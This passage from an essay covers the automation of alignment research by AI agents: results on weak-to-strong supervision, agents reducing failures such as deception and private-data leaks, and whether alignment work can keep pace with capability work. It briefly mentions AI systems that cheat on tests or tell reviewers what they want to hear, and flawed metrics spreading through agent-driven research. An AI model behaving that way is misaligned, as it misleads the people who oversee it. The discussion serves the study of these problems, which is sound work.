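The agents' best method carried over to two new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they measured the model's preferences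 too crudely. They tested only one idea, so the failure does not show that such methods cannot work at that scale.

### Turning a safety question into a score

The question behind the study is whether people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues could score progress on it only because they had the correct answers and could hide them from the agents. In the situation that worries alignment researchers, nobody can provide those answers, so nobody can measure *s* or calculate the score. A laboratory can therefore measure the method's success only on tasks where it doesn't need the method. Researchers would have to judge by argument whether success with two small models would carry over to people supervising a superintelligent system.

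People set the direction by choosing the problem and how to score it, which Anthropic considers their only meaningful contribution. It also says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Agents might eventually design the evaluations too, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a hidden flaw in an agent's metric would spread to all the research that optimizes that metric.

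Some safety questions are easier to score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes success in alignment research as enormously challenging to measure, but common failures as measurable. In this follow-up study, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten failures, including deception and leaks of private information, and the agents outperformed 28 researchers. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize. The comparison with the researchers favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150.

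Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a self-improvement loop, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The result is promising for known failures, but new or rare ones have no benchmark to optimize.

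Harder failures may also take longer to observe. Each training run in the main experiments took about 30 minutes, so one machine could make 150 attempts in about three days. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, 150 attempts would take one machine well over a year. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

### Capability work that is also hard to check

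Much capability research also has slow or noisy checks, and decisions about what to scale up have no good score, so capability and alignment research differ less than the inference assumes. Carlsmith notes that AI systems that cheat on tests or tell reviewers what they want to hear will hold back capability research too. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve these problems, and the solutions may also help alignment research.

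This reassurance has limits. A mistake in a safety assessment could have irreversible consequences, whereas one in capability research may just waste a training run. Companies may also build much more powerful systems before they learn to check open-ended work. Carlsmith accepts, in a reply to a comment on the essay, that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

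A shortage of computing power could still let AI speed up alignment research before capability research. According to Carlsmith, alignment experiments often need less computing power. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario in which AI becomes useful in many areas of research in 2030, but capability progress depends mostly on larger training runs, so extra labor barely helps. By the time AI can speed up capability work in 2032, researchers have solved key safety problems. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against this order of events, because it attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute.

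Even if capability research speeds up first, alignment research may not fall dangerously behind. The two fields have no common unit of progress, and *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for each level of capability before AI reaches it. AI companies could at least locate the delay by recording how much time AI saves on alignment and capability projects whose results can be checked in similar ways. If scored safety work speeds up as much as scored capability work, better benchmarks would help alignment research keep pace on known failures, and only work that people can judge solely by argument would lag.
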